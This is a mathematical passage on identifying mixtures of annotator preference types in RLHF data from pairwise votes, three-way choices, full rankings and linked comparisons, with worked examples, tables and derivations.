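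An analyst sometimes knows each type's share in advance, for example after recruiting 70 annotators from one country and 30 from another, if nationality determines type. The number of unknowns then drops to K(n−1), and the counting bound drops to 2K items. For two types, the bound is four items, which give six probabilities for six unknowns.

For known shares, Zhang and colleagues prove uniqueness only with five or more items and shares of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. The proof has the same structure as before, except that they leave out the extra equations and identify the false solutions by hand. After the denominators are cleared, the equations have three solutions. Two of these are false because one type gives zero weight to every item except the first, which makes the original fractions 0/0. They say the same procedure can check other shares, one value at a time.

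The theorem for unknown shares already covers nearly all of these cases. If the exceptions have no volume in the combined space of shares and rewards, then for almost every fixed share they have no volume in the space of rewards. The separate result establishes that this holds for a share of exactly 0.7, which the theorem might have missed.

An exact 50–50 split is also a particular value, and neither result covers it. This omission matters in practice because researchers who deliberately recruit two groups often make them equal in size.

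### Three or more types

Zhang and colleagues' method applies in principle to mixtures of more than two types, but they leave that case to future work. The September 2026 survey by Fang and colleagues lists several papers on identifying and learning mixtures, but its passage on them gives no theorem about recovering three or more types from single comparisons.

Part of the answer can be worked out by hand. The argument below comes from the definitions and is not a published theorem. It shows that for three types on seven items, the 21 probabilities constrain all 20 unknowns, as the count suggests.

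If a type ranks the seven items with a large reward gap L between each item and the next, its annotators choose the worse of two neighbouring items with probability about e^(−L), and the worse of two items two places apart with probability only about e^(−2L). A slight change in one gap therefore affects the answers on that neighbouring pair far more than on any other pair, so each neighbouring pair reveals one gap.

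Now take three types whose rankings, from best to worst, have no neighbouring pair in common:

- Type 1: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7
- Type 2: 7, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2
- Type 3: 1, 4, 7, 3, 6, 2, 5

Each of the three rankings has six neighbouring pairs, so we can recover the 18 reward gaps from 18 of the 21 pairs. We can recover the shares from the other three pairs, 1–5, 1–7 and 2–7. Only type 1 prefers item 2 to item 7, so item 2 wins that comparison with a probability close to π_1. Types 1 and 3 prefer item 1 to item 5, so item 1 wins with a probability close to π_1 + π_3.

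All 20 unknowns therefore affect the table independently, which means that the matrix of derivatives, with 21 rows and 20 columns, has rank 20. This holds for one extreme kind of population, but the determinants that decide the rank are analytic functions of the parameters, and an analytic function that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere. The rank is therefore 20 for almost every population of three types on seven items, so almost every such population shares its table with at most finitely many others.

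Proving that there are finitely many solutions is weaker than proving that there is only one, apart from the numbering of the types. Finishing the proof by the method of Zhang and colleagues would require finding a safe test population with exactly six solutions, one for each way of numbering three types. That calculation involves 21 equations in 20 unknowns instead of ten in nine, and the computation needed to find a Gröbner basis grows quickly as unknowns are added.

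The same argument applies to two types. With five items, no pair is adjacent in both of the rankings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4, 2, 5, 3, 1, and the two types disagree about the pairs adjacent in neither. This confirms without a computer that almost every two-type population has finitely many alternatives. The argument also shows that, for any fixed shares, including 50–50, and almost all rewards, no other population sufficiently close to the true one gives the same table. If the shares are known, four items leave finitely many candidates, because the rankings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 1, 3 together include all six pairs as neighbours, but this does not establish whether there is only one candidate.

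Algebraic geometers would describe this with secant varieties. The tables that a single type can produce form a curved surface of dimension n − 1. A mixture of two types lies on a line through two points of that surface, and a mixture of three types lies on a plane through three points. The closure of all such lines or planes is a secant variety, and it is called defective if it has fewer dimensions than expected from counting parameters. Goodman's latent classes give a defective secant variety, but the rankings above show that three Bradley–Terry types on seven items do not.

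### Two claims that seem to conflict

The theorem and the lemma of Chidambaram and colleagues are both correct, though they may seem to conflict. The lemma requires only one population for which recovery fails, which is compatible with the theorem because the theorem allows failures on a set of populations with volume zero.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states the lemma without its qualifications. It says that when annotators vary, pairwise choices alone leave the distribution of their preferences "not identifiable from finite data". This confuses identification with estimation, since no finite sample, even of rankings, determines a distribution exactly.

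The survey also sets no limit on the number of types. If any number is allowed, the statement is true of every fixed list of items, because a finite table cannot determine an arbitrary distribution of preferences. But complete rankings of the list cannot determine it either, so the survey's remedy also fails. If the number of types is limited, whether pairwise comparisons are enough to recover them depends on the length of the list. With five items, they are enough for almost every population of two types but almost no population of three, because three types have 14 unknowns and there are only ten probabilities.

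This success depends on the analyst being right about the number of types. The theorem proves that no other two-type population fits the table, but it does not rule out three-type populations that fit equally well.

### Why volume zero is weak comfort

The exceptional set contains some ordinary populations. The most ordinary has only one type, which is what standard RLHF assumes. If everyone has the same rewards, an analyst who fits two types can divide the annotators between two identical copies of that type in any proportion, so the shares are undetermined.

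Another exception is a population in which one type clicks at random, as some careless annotators probably do in most annotation projects. As with the annotators who either prefer errors or pay no attention, a group of random clickers gives the same votes as a group half its size with preferences opposite to everyone else's. Both descriptions have two types, so knowing the number of types or adding more items doesn't help to tell them apart.

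A population drawn at random is unlikely to come close to these exceptions. Each of the families just described has n dimensions (n − 1 rewards and one share) in a space of 2n − 1, so on five items the chance of landing within a small distance ε of one of them shrinks like ε⁴. On longer lists it shrinks faster. But this defence of the theorem assumes that populations are drawn at random. People who share most of their tastes, or who click carelessly, are systematically near the exceptional set.

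Being near it is nearly as bad as being on it. Consider two populations that compare items A to E:

| | Share | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, first type | 70% | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Population 1, second type | 30% | −2 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Population 2, first type | 40% | 2 | 1.15 | 0 | −0.85 | −2 |
| Population 2, second type | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

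The numbers under the letters are rewards. In population 1, three annotators in ten choose E over A about 98% of the time. In population 2 nobody has any preference for E over A, and six in ten annotators have no preferences at all. The types in population 1 are close to opposite but not exactly so, since the second type likes B and D slightly more than a true opposite would. The votes come out as follows:

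| Pair | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 58.12% | 58.02% |
| A over C | 65.23% | 65.23% |
| A over D | 67.86% | 67.81% |
| A over E | 69.28% | 69.28% |
| B over C | 60.47% | 60.38% |
| B over D | 65.23% | 65.23% |
| B over E | 68.40% | 68.36% |
| C over D | 58.12% | 58.02% |
| C over E | 65.23% | 65.23% |
| D over E | 60.47% | 60.38% |

No pair differs by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem implies that almost every population very close to population 1 is identifiable, and those populations give practically the same percentages as population 1. It does not guarantee that any particular population, including population 1, is identifiable.

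The match is so close because the second population can offset most of the departure from exact opposition. If the second type in population 1 were exactly opposite to the first, the two populations could be made to agree perfectly. Shifting that type's reward gap on some pair by a small amount δ changes the pooled probability by about 0.3·σ′·δ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve at that gap. Shifting the 40% type in population 2 by three quarters of δ changes that population's pooled probability by the same amount, 0.4·σ′·0.75δ. The remaining difference is proportional to δ² and, for these shares, is at most about 0.025·δ² on any pair.

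Here δ is at most 0.2, so the two populations can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points on any pair. If the second type gave B and D an extra 0.4 instead of 0.2, the largest difference would be about 0.4 points. Longer lists supply more pairs but do not raise the limit for a given δ.

The difference in the table would reach two standard errors after about a million votes on the pair A and B. Halving δ would cut the difference to a quarter and raise the number of votes needed sixteenfold.

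## What changes when annotators choose among three responses or rank several?

An analyst needs about a million votes on A against B to tell the last two populations apart. If each annotator instead picks a favourite from A, C and E, about 45 votes are enough. Everyone in population 1 strongly prefers A to E or E to A, so only 11.7% choose C. In population 2, the indifferent 60% choose C one time in three, which raises the overall share choosing C to 24.7%.

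### Why a third option breaks the symmetry

Suppose half the annotators give three items the rewards 2, 0 and 0, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 0. The two types have opposite rewards, so every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. When annotators choose among all three items, the first type picks item 1 with probability e²/(e² + 2), or 78.7%, and the second with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + 2), or 6.3%. Item 1 therefore wins 42.5% of the votes, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent.

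Rankings add information about how an item's positions spread around their average, which pairwise votes do not determine. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the multinomial logit model to rankings, an annotator picks a favourite, then a favourite from the items that remain, and so on. The probability that one item ranks above another is then its Bradley–Terry probability of beating that other item. Adding up item 1's pairwise probabilities gives the average number of items below it, so pairwise votes determine its average position. With the opposite types, item 1 comes first 42.5% of the time, second 15.0% and last 42.5%. With indifferent annotators, each position has probability one third. Its average position is second in both cases. When there are only two items, there is no middle position, so the average determines how often an item takes each position.

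A third option also separates the four populations that all gave the first response 65.2% of the votes in a pairwise comparison. Here the third response is one that every annotator values exactly as much as the second:

| Population (reward gap) | First response wins, two options | First response wins, three options | Variance of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at +2, 30% at −2 | 65.2% | 57.0% | 3.36 |
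| 55% at +2, 15% at −2, 30% at 0 | 65.2% | 54.2% | 2.16 |
| 40% at +2, 60% at 0 | 65.2% | 51.5% | 0.96 |
| 40% at +2, 30% at +5, 30% at −5 | 65.2% | 61.2% | 15.96 |

In these populations, the first response does better the more annotators disagree. About 330 votes would distinguish the first row from the third.

A developer can easily discard this information. If annotators rank three responses and the developer stores each ranking as three separate pairs, without recording which pairs came from the same ranking, the data are again anonymous single comparisons, and opposite types cancel out.

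### Rewards that depend on features

*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proved that choice probabilities in the mixed logit model determine the distribution of β without any assumption about its shape. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for RLHF and conclude that, with infinitely many annotators, it is enough for each annotator to choose once among three responses to identify this distribution.

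One short route to the result extends the series used earlier for pairs. Let the second and third responses have the same features, and let the first differ from them by s·v. An annotator picks the first with probability

1/(1 + 2e^(−sβ·v)) = σ(sβ·v − ln 2).

Two equal rivals therefore shift the logistic curve sideways by ln 2, away from the point about which it is symmetric. With m₁, m₂ and so on again standing for the averages of β·v, its square and its higher powers, the pooled share is

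1/3 + 2m₁s/9 + m₂s²/27 − m₃s³/81 − 5m₄s⁴/972 + …

Unlike the series for pairs, which contained only odd moments, this series contains every moment, because none of its coefficients is zero. Up to a nonzero factor, the coefficient of sⁿ is the nth Eulerian polynomial evaluated at t = −2. The first four of these polynomials are 1, 1 + t, 1 + 4t + t² and 1 + 11t + 11t² + t³. Their coefficients are whole numbers, and the first and last are always 1, so the only possible rational roots are 1 and −1, and −2 is never a root. With two options, t = −1, which is a root of the polynomial for every even n, so the even moments disappear. With J options, t = −(J − 1), which is never a root when J is greater than two, so every moment appears.

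As with pairs, exact probabilities near s = 0 in all directions v determine these moments for the whole vector β, but now the even moments are included. The theorem's other conditions are close to the three given for pairs.

The theorem's condition on tails uses M_l, the average of the lth power of β's length. Every M_l must be finite, and the sum of M_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite (the Carleman condition). The terms of this sum shrink like 1/√l for a normal distribution and like 1/l for exponential tails, so the sum is infinite in both cases. For a lognormal distribution the terms shrink geometrically, so the sum is finite and the condition fails.

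The features must again vary within some region around zero. For language models, this means annotators must see sets of responses that differ slightly in each feature, in every combination. Fox and colleagues stress that local variation alone is enough, but it provides little evidence because annotators have almost no preference among three nearly identical responses. If m₂ = 4 and s = 0.1, the second moment moves the pooled share by 0.15 percentage points, and detecting a shift that small takes about 400,000 votes. In practice, an analyst would rely on responses that differ a lot and on an assumed shape for the distribution.

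Finally, β must again be independent of the features an annotator sees. This condition fails if annotators write their own prompts, or if a company sends medical questions to doctors and everything else to other people.

### Two types on a fixed list of items

Sets of three also help when the items have no features and each type has a separate reward for every item. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) show in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* that choices from sets of three distinguish the two populations with weights t and 1/t described earlier. With t = 4, annotators choosing among items 1, 2 and 3 pick item 3 in 38.9% of cases in the first population and 19.0% in the second.

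Their main theorem covers two types of equal size. If two such populations have the same choice probabilities on every set of two or three items, they are the same population, up to relabeling the types. This is strict identifiability, because it holds for all positive weights. It includes opposite types, provided the analyst knows that the shares are equal.

The proof works on three items at a time. If each type's weights add up to 1, the share of annotators who choose an item from all three is the average of the two types' weights for that item. These averages are therefore known, and only the gap between the two weights on each item remains to be found. Unless the types agree on some item, one type must give more weight than the other to two of the three items. Chierichetti and colleagues show that any second solution would need a larger gap on one of these two items and a smaller gap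 on the other, and that no such solution satisfies all the equations.

When there are more than three items, the two types recovered from one set of three must be matched with the two recovered from another, but neither solution shows which type corresponds to which. Chierichetti and colleagues look for two items whose relative weights differ between the types, then combine this pair with each remaining item in turn. For n items, this requires the exact choice probabilities of about 6n sets.

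So few sets are enough only if the analyst can choose new sets after seeing the results of earlier ones. Suppose both types give every item weight 1, except that one type gives item i weight 2, and either the same type or the other gives item j weight 2. The analyst can tell whether the same type gives both items the higher weight only from a set containing both i and j. An analyst who must fix the sets in advance doesn't know which items these are, so the sets must cover nearly every pair, and the number of small sets needed grows like n².

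When the shares are unequal, some populations are impossible to recover from sets of two and three. Chierichetti and colleagues give an example with types of two thirds and one third, in which every item except item 1 has weight 1:

| | Item 1's weight, larger type | Item 1's weight, smaller type | Wins against one item | Wins against two | Wins against three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 4/9 | 64 | 53.3% | 44.4% | 40.4% |
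| Second population | 4 | 0 | 53.3% | 44.4% | 38.1% |

A third of annotators in the first population nearly always choose item 1, while a third in the second never choose it. Sets of four are the smallest for which the two populations' overall choice frequencies differ. The weight of 0 simplifies the arithmetic, but a similar example exists with only positive weights.

Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, shows that such failures are rare if the shares are known and unequal. Eliminating unknowns reduces the problem to quartic equations in a single weight. The true weight solves all of them, so a second population can fit only if the quartics have another root in common. That happens only where a certain polynomial in the true weights, called a resultant, equals zero, and the set of such weights has no volume. One version of this polynomial has more than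 400,000 terms, so nobody is likely to find the exceptions by inspecting it. (With equal shares the resultant is always zero, because swapping the two types gives a second solution, but the theorem of Chierichetti and colleagues covers that case.)

Tang's proof is hard to apply in practice because, for n items, it uses choices from sets of n and n − 1 items, and no annotator can sensibly pick a favourite from 100 responses. Tang also conjectures that there are no exceptions with four or more items, as long as the analyst knows the choice probabilities for every set. The example in the table is consistent with this, because choices from sets of four do distinguish its populations.

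Zhang and colleagues prove the result closest to a realistic design. Choices from sets of three are enough to generically identify two types if there are at least four items, whether or not the types' shares are known. Their theorem for pairs needs at least five items. Four items form four sets of three with two free probabilities each, which gives eight probabilities for seven unknowns, whereas the six pairs give only six.

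The advantage of sets of three over pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Seven items give 70 free probabilities from sets of three and 21 from pairs, so the count allows up to ten types instead of three. But the theorem covers only two types. With three items, asking for the favourite among A, B and C gives only two free probabilities, while the brevity and thoroughness types have five unknowns. Adding the three pairs brings the total to five, but Chierichetti and colleagues' example, restricted to three items, shows that this is still not always enough.

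### Full rankings

A full ranking contains much more information than a single choice, but rankings of three responses can still fail to determine two types. In this example the numbers under the letters are weights:

| | Share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, first type | 20% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Population 1, second type | 80% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Population 2, first type | 70% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
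| Population 2, second type | 30% | 8 | 1 | 1 |

In both populations, A comes first in 52.0% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Everyone is indifferent between B and C, so each of the six rankings has the same probability in population 1 as in population 2. Yet a fifth of annotators in population 1 like A least, while both types in population 2 like it best.

The example follows a construction in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which proves that K types are not identifiable, in the strict sense, from full rankings of 2K − 1 or fewer items. The proof reduces the question to one about the rank of a matrix.

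1. Write the probabilities of all m! rankings of m items, for a single type, as a column of numbers. A mixture's ranking probabilities are the average of its types' columns, weighted by their shares.
2. Suppose two different K-type mixtures have the same ranking probabilities. Subtracting one average from the other gives zero, so the columns involved, at most 2K of them, are linearly dependent.
3. If every choice of 2K different types gives linearly independent columns, two such mixtures therefore cannot exist, and K types are identifiable.

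For the negative result, Zhao and colleagues give all items except one the same weight, so that only that item's position matters. With 2K − 1 items, each type can be described by a column of 2K − 1 probabilities, one for each position the item can take. Any 2K such columns must be linearly dependent, and Zhao and colleagues show that exactly half the coefficients in the dependency are positive. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two mixtures of K types each, with the same distribution over rankings. In the table above, K is 2 and the four types are the four columns.

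Rankings of four or more items strictly identify two types, even if the shares are unknown. This follows because Zhao and colleagues show that any four different types have linearly independent columns. In one of their main cases, each item's weight is a linear function of the first item's weight. A dependency among the columns would then give a cubic polynomial with four different roots, which is impossible. The same result cannot hold for pairwise votes because of opposite types.

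For larger numbers of types, Zhao and colleagues prove generic identifiability when there are m ≥ 6 items and K is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down. The contrast with pairwise votes is large:

| Items | Types that rankings generically identify | Most types that pairwise percentages could determine |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 24 | 4 |
| 12 | 120 | 5 |

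The middle column shows how many types the theorem guarantees can be identified, though rankings may identify more. The right-hand column shows the upper limit set by counting unknowns. At six items, the guarantee adds nothing to the strict theorem, which already covers two types.

The factorial comes from a tensor argument that divides the items into three groups and uses only the order within each group. In the Plackett–Luce model, these three orders are independent once the annotator's type is known. The probabilities of all combinations of the three orders therefore form a three-way table that is a sum of K tables, one per type, each the product of three lists of probabilities. Kruskal's theorem covers tables with this structure.

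The theorem guarantees a unique decomposition if the three groups' ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, where a group's rank is the largest number r such that every r of the K types have linearly independent lists. Two groups can have q = ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋ items each, which leaves at least two for the third. A group of q items has q! possible orders, so its K lists can be linearly independent if K ≤ q!, and generically they are. The first two groups then have rank K each and the third has rank at least 2, so the sum is at least 2K + 2.

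Zhao and colleagues apply their theorems to a study by Gormley and Murphy, who fitted four types to ballots from an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Five candidates are too few to identify even three types in the strict sense, and the theorem on generic identifiability requires at least six. Another set of blocs, with different shares, might therefore fit the ballots equally well. Zhao and colleagues do not show that one exists, but they argue that anyone who interprets such blocs should justify their uniqueness.

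This warning is fair but weaker than it may sound, because the populations that Zhao and colleagues use to prove non-identifiability give the same weight to every candidate but one, and real voting blocs are unlikely to look like that. Rankings of five candidates also provide 119 free probabilities for 19 unknowns. The rankings may well determine the Irish blocs uniquely, but these theorems do not prove it.

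### Strong preferences over four items

Rankings of three items at a time may not show which preferences the same annotator holds. Suppose half of one population always ranks four items A, B, C, D, and the other half always ranks them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half the annotators always rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Both populations give the same mix of rankings on every set of three items.

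No data on sets of three can distinguish these populations, even if annotators rank each set completely. For example, when they rank A, C and D, both populations produce A, C, D half the time and A, D, C the other half. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and detecting this difference requires data on all four items at once. A full ranking of the four distinguishes the populations, because half the first population ranks them A, B, C, D and nobody in the second does.

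This is consistent with the theorems about sets of three, which assume finite weights, because an annotator who never deviates from a ranking has infinite reward gaps. With finite gaps, the populations differ slightly. If each item's reward exceeds the next one's by g, the share choosing C from the set A, C, D differs by 2.1 percentage points at g = 3, 0.3 at g = 5 and less than 0.05 at g = 7. The types are therefore harder to recover here when annotators are more consistent, although consistency usually makes rewards easier to estimate.

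### Similar responses can look like types

All these results assume that each type follows the multinomial logit model exactly, and three-way choices depend on this assumption more than pairs do. In the earlier example, two opposite types together choose item 1 42.5% of the time. Annotators who are all indifferent can produce the same data if items 2 and 3 are near copies of each other. If 55% of them treat the copies as one option, and so pick item 1 half the time, while the rest choose evenly among the three, item 1 again wins 42.5% of the votes and every pair still splits 50–50. An analyst who trusted the model would wrongly infer two types with opposite preferences.

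A motivating example from Chierichetti and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They imagine authors who submit papers to a computer vision conference 60% of the time, whether one or two machine learning conferences are also available. A single multinomial logit model cannot produce this pattern because, as with the new bus line, an added option would take the same proportion of choices from every other option. Chierichetti and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of author, but the same choices would come from a single kind who first picks a field at random, vision 60% of the time and machine learning 40%, and then picks a conference within it.

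A good fit does not rule this out. McFadden and Train showed that mixtures of multinomial logits can approximate any random utility model, in which each person draws a value for every option from some distribution and picks the option with the highest value. A mixture with enough types can therefore fit the effect of similar options as if it were disagreement between people. Since language models often produce similar responses to the same prompt, annotation projects that use sets of three should check for this effect, for example by testing whether the apparent types persist when all three responses are clearly different.

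### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues also ran the personality experiment described earlier with choices among three phrases. The phrases come from MPI, a dataset of 990 descriptions of behaviour such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase has a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits, and a user's reward for it is the score times the user's weight on that trait.

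| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True personality labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Inferred types, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Inferred types, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Clusters of similar text, three phrases | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Clusters of similar text, two phrases | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| One model for all users | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

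The figures are again the accuracy of the best-suited model. The clustering method, a simpler baseline, groups users by the text of their answers and then trains a model for each group.

Training with three phrases instead of two raised accuracy for the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, by 6.9 points for the first and 3.4 for the second. On average, this closed about a fifth of the gap between two-phrase training and training with the true labels. For the third personality, which has no opposite in the population, two phrases did slightly better than three, and the single model did better than either. On the other measure, how strongly a model favours the chosen phrase over the rejected one, three phrases beat two for all three personalities. Chidambaram and colleagues write that three-way choices performed best on both measures, but for accuracy this holds only for the opposite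 personalities.

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement comes from breaking the symmetry. A choice among three phrases carries more information than a choice between two, even when everyone has the same preferences, so some improvement was likely even without breaking the symmetry. A control population without opposite types would have separated the two effects. The third personality comes closest to such a control, and its accuracy did not improve.

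The setting also does not meet the conditions of the theorem that motivated it, because the feature vectors do not fill any region around zero. Each phrase scores −1, 0 or +1 on a single trait, so there are at most 11 different vectors. The simulated users follow the multinomial logit model exactly, so the experiment does not test what happens when people treat similar responses as one option.

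## How many comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types?

A second pairwise comparison from the same annotator can replace a third option, as long as the data show that both answers came from one person. The population of brevity and thoroughness types had a rival in which four in ten annotators dislike vagueness and the rest slightly prefer A. Both populations give exactly the same percentages on all three pairs, so single votes cannot tell them apart, however many are collected. But if each annotator compares A with B and then B with C, 30.4% choose A and then B in the first population, compared with 34.0% in the rival. About 180 annotators are then enough to tell the two populations apart.

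Answers linked to the same annotator are informative about the types because they are independent given the annotator's type, so any correlation between them must come from the types. Everything below assumes this independence, which can fail when annotators tire or remember their earlier answers.

### Two linked comparisons and two types

Let the first of two types have share π. On pair a, its members choose the first item with probability p_a, and members of the second type do so with probability q_a. The pooled share is μ_a = πp_a + (1 − π)q_a. The covariance between answers to two different pairs is the share of annotators who choose the first item both times, minus the product of the two pooled shares. It equals

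c_ab = π(1 − π)(p_a − q_a)(p_b − q_b).

Let g_a = √(π(1 − π))·(p_a − q_a), so that c_ab = g_a·g_b. With three pairs, g_a² = c_ab·c_ac/c_bc, and the signs of the covariances determine the relative signs of the g's. Reversing all the signs only swaps the labels of the two types. No annotator has to answer all three pairs, because each covariance needs only annotators who answered both of its pairs.

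The win probabilities are then

p_a = μ_a + t·g_a and q_a = μ_a − g_a/t, where t = √((1 − π)/π).

The pooled shares and covariances determine every μ and g, but they leave t free. One unknown therefore remains, which is the share of the first type. For the brevity and thoroughness types, g is 0.294 for A–B, −0.147 for B–C and 0.147 for A–C. Two populations that fit all six observed numbers are:

| | Share | A over B | B over C | A over C |
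|---|---|---|---|---|
| True population, first type | 60% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| True population, second type | 40% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Alternative, first type | 50% | 85.4% | 47.3% | 82.7% |
| Alternative, second type | 50% | 26.6% | 76.7% | 53.3% |

The Bradley–Terry model rules out the alternative. Within a type, the reward gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. In the alternative's first type, the win probabilities imply gaps of 1.77 from A to B, −0.11 from B to C, and 1.56 from A to C. The first two add up to 1.66, not 1.56, so no rewards can produce all three win probabilities.

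In fact, no share other than 60% works. The following proof comes from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

1. Write each type's win probabilities as μ_a + s·g_a. The first type has s = t and the second has s = −1/t, so the two values of s multiply to −1.
2. Let x, y and z be a type's win probabilities for A–B, B–C and A–C. The Bradley–Terry constraint is xy(1 − z) = (1 − x)(1 − y)z. Substituting μ_a + s·g_a for each probability gives a cubic equation in s, which has at most three roots.
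3. Both true types are roots. A rival population would need a different pair of roots whose product is also −1, so it would have to combine one true root with the remaining root. But if that product is −1, the remaining root equals the other true one, and the rival is the true population after all.

In the example, the roots are 0.816, −1.225 and −0.204. The first two are the true types, and they are the only pair whose product is −1.

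The proof requires the two types to have different win probabilities on all three pairs, because otherwise one of the g's is zero and the cubic may vanish. Under this condition, two linked comparisons identify any two types on three items, including opposite types of equal size, which single comparisons cannot detect. Recovery can fail when the types have the same win probability on a pair. For instance, if both types are indifferent between B and C, each type's win probabilities for A–B and A–C are equal, so the constraint holds for every value of s and the share stays unknown.

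### Two linked comparisons and any number of types

In the linear reward model β·ψ, two linked comparisons can identify the whole population, however many types it has. This also follows from the definitions, and it completes the earlier argument about odd and even parts.

Code an answer as +1 if the annotator picks the first response and −1 otherwise. If the responses' features differ by d, the average answer of an annotator with preference vector β is 2σ(β·d) − 1, which equals tanh(β·d/2). This is an odd function of β, so single answers reveal only the odd part of the population. Now let the same annotator answer a second pair, whose features differ by d′. The average product of the two answers is

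tanh(β·d/2) · tanh(β·d′/2).

Replacing β by −β changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. Products of two answers therefore depend only on the even part, which cannot be determined from single answers.

To extract the even moments, let both pairs differ by the same small multiple s of a direction v. Averaging over annotators gives

average product = m₂s²/4 − m₄s⁴/24 + 17m₆s⁶/2880 − …,

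where m₂, m₄ and m₆ are again the averages of the second, fourth and sixth powers of β·v. No even moment drops out of the series, because tanh² equals 1 minus the derivative of tanh, and every odd power in the series for tanh has a nonzero coefficient. Exact probabilities near s = 0 thus determine all the even moments, and single answers supply the odd ones. Doing this for all directions v gives every moment of β, and with them the distribution.

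The derivation requires the same three conditions as for single comparisons: features that vary around zero, light tails, and preferences that are independent of the pairs shown. It also requires the two answers to be independent given β. The four populations that all gave the first response 65.2% of the votes show how much a second answer adds:

| Population (reward gap) | Votes for first response | Annotators who answer the same way twice |
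|---|---|---|
| 70% at +2, 30% at −2 | 65.2% | 79.0% |
| 55% at +2, 15% at −2, 30% at 0 | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| 40% at +2, 60% at 0 | 65.2% | 61.6% |
| 40% at +2, 30% at +5, 30% at −5 | 65.2% | 90.8% |

Two different annotators agree 54.6% of the time in all four populations.

In their abstract, Chidambaram and colleagues describe pairwise comparisons as insufficient "from finite user data and infinite users", but their lemma covers only one comparison per user. With two comparisons per user, the claim is false under the conditions above, which are nearly those of the theorem they use to recommend three-way choices. Linked pairs are also more efficient than three-way choices when responses are very similar. With m₂ = 4 and s = 0.1, detecting the second moment takes about 40,000 annotators who each answer two pairs, compared with about 400,000 three-way choices.

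The independence condition is the weak point. Suppose every annotator is indifferent between two responses but, on seeing the same pair again, repeats the earlier answer from memory 58% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Annotators then give the same answer twice 79% of the time, and the votes split 50–50. A population split evenly between reward gaps of +2 and −2 produces the same figures. Using two different prompts whose responses differ in the same features would avoid this problem, since the derivation requires only equal feature differences.

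### What a third answer adds

With three linked answers, an analyst can find two types without the Bradley–Terry model. Take each answer's deviation from its pooled share, multiply the three deviations together and average over annotators. The result is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) times the product of the three gaps p − q. Dividing by g_a·g_b·g_c leaves

(1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)),

which falls steadily as π rises and so determines the share. For the brevity and thoroughness types it equals −0.408, which gives π = 0.6. The two types must again differ on all three pairs.

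The same contrast between two answers and three holds for any number of types. Answers to two questions form a two-way table. Allman and colleagues, citing Kruskal, note that such a table has no unique decomposition into hidden classes when two or more classes produced it, although the three-way table formed by answers to three questions often does.

A simple case shows why. Divide the questions into two blocks and one extra question. For type k, let u_k list the probabilities of every pattern of answers to the first block, let v_k do the same for the second, and let x_k be the probability of choosing the first item on the extra question. Tabulate the first block's patterns against the second's for all annotators, and call this table M. Then count only the annotators who chose the first item on the extra question, and call that table M₁. For any number λ,

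M₁ − λM = Σ π_k (x_k − λ) u_k v_kᵀ.

If the K lists u_k are linearly independent, and so are the lists v_k, this matrix has rank K unless λ equals one of the x_k, in which case its rank is lower. The analyst can therefore compute the types' probabilities on the extra question from the two tables. If these probabilities are all different, each drop in rank isolates one type, and the analyst can then compute that type's other probabilities and its share. Tensor-based estimation methods use the same idea.

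Kruskal's theorem, already used for full rankings, is more general and requires only that the three blocks' ranks, as defined there, add up to at least 2K + 2. In the simple case the ranks are K, K and 2, which add up to exactly 2K + 2.

### The generic bound and cycles of pairs

Each block needs enough possible patterns to tell K types apart. A block of b pairwise questions has 2^b patterns, so it needs about log₂K questions. Allman and colleagues conclude that

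2⌈log₂K⌉ + 1

linked answers generically identify K types, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three answers for two types, five for three or four types, and seven for eight types.

Three of these figures cannot be lowered for arbitrary yes-or-no questions that everyone answers once. For two types, two questions give only three free probabilities, but there are five unknowns. For three types, Goodman's case shows that four questions are not enough. For four types, four questions give 15 free probabilities for 19 unknowns. For eight types, comparing the number of free probabilities with the number of unknowns rules out five questions but not six.

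The theorem assumes that each type's probability on every question can vary freely, but cycles in the comparison graph restrict these probabilities for Bradley–Terry types. If the compared pairs are A–B, B–C and C–D, there is no cycle, so the three reward gaps can be chosen freely. Almost every set of rewards then gives win probabilities outside the theorem's exceptional set, and the bound still applies. It also applies when each question compares two responses to a different prompt, provided that the analyst lets each prompt have its own reward gap.

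When the compared pairs include a cycle, the permitted win probabilities have zero volume in the space of all win probabilities, so they could in principle all lie in the exceptional set. Allman and colleagues face the same difficulty when the analyst knows the shares in advance, and they check that Kruskal's condition still holds for almost all the remaining parameters.

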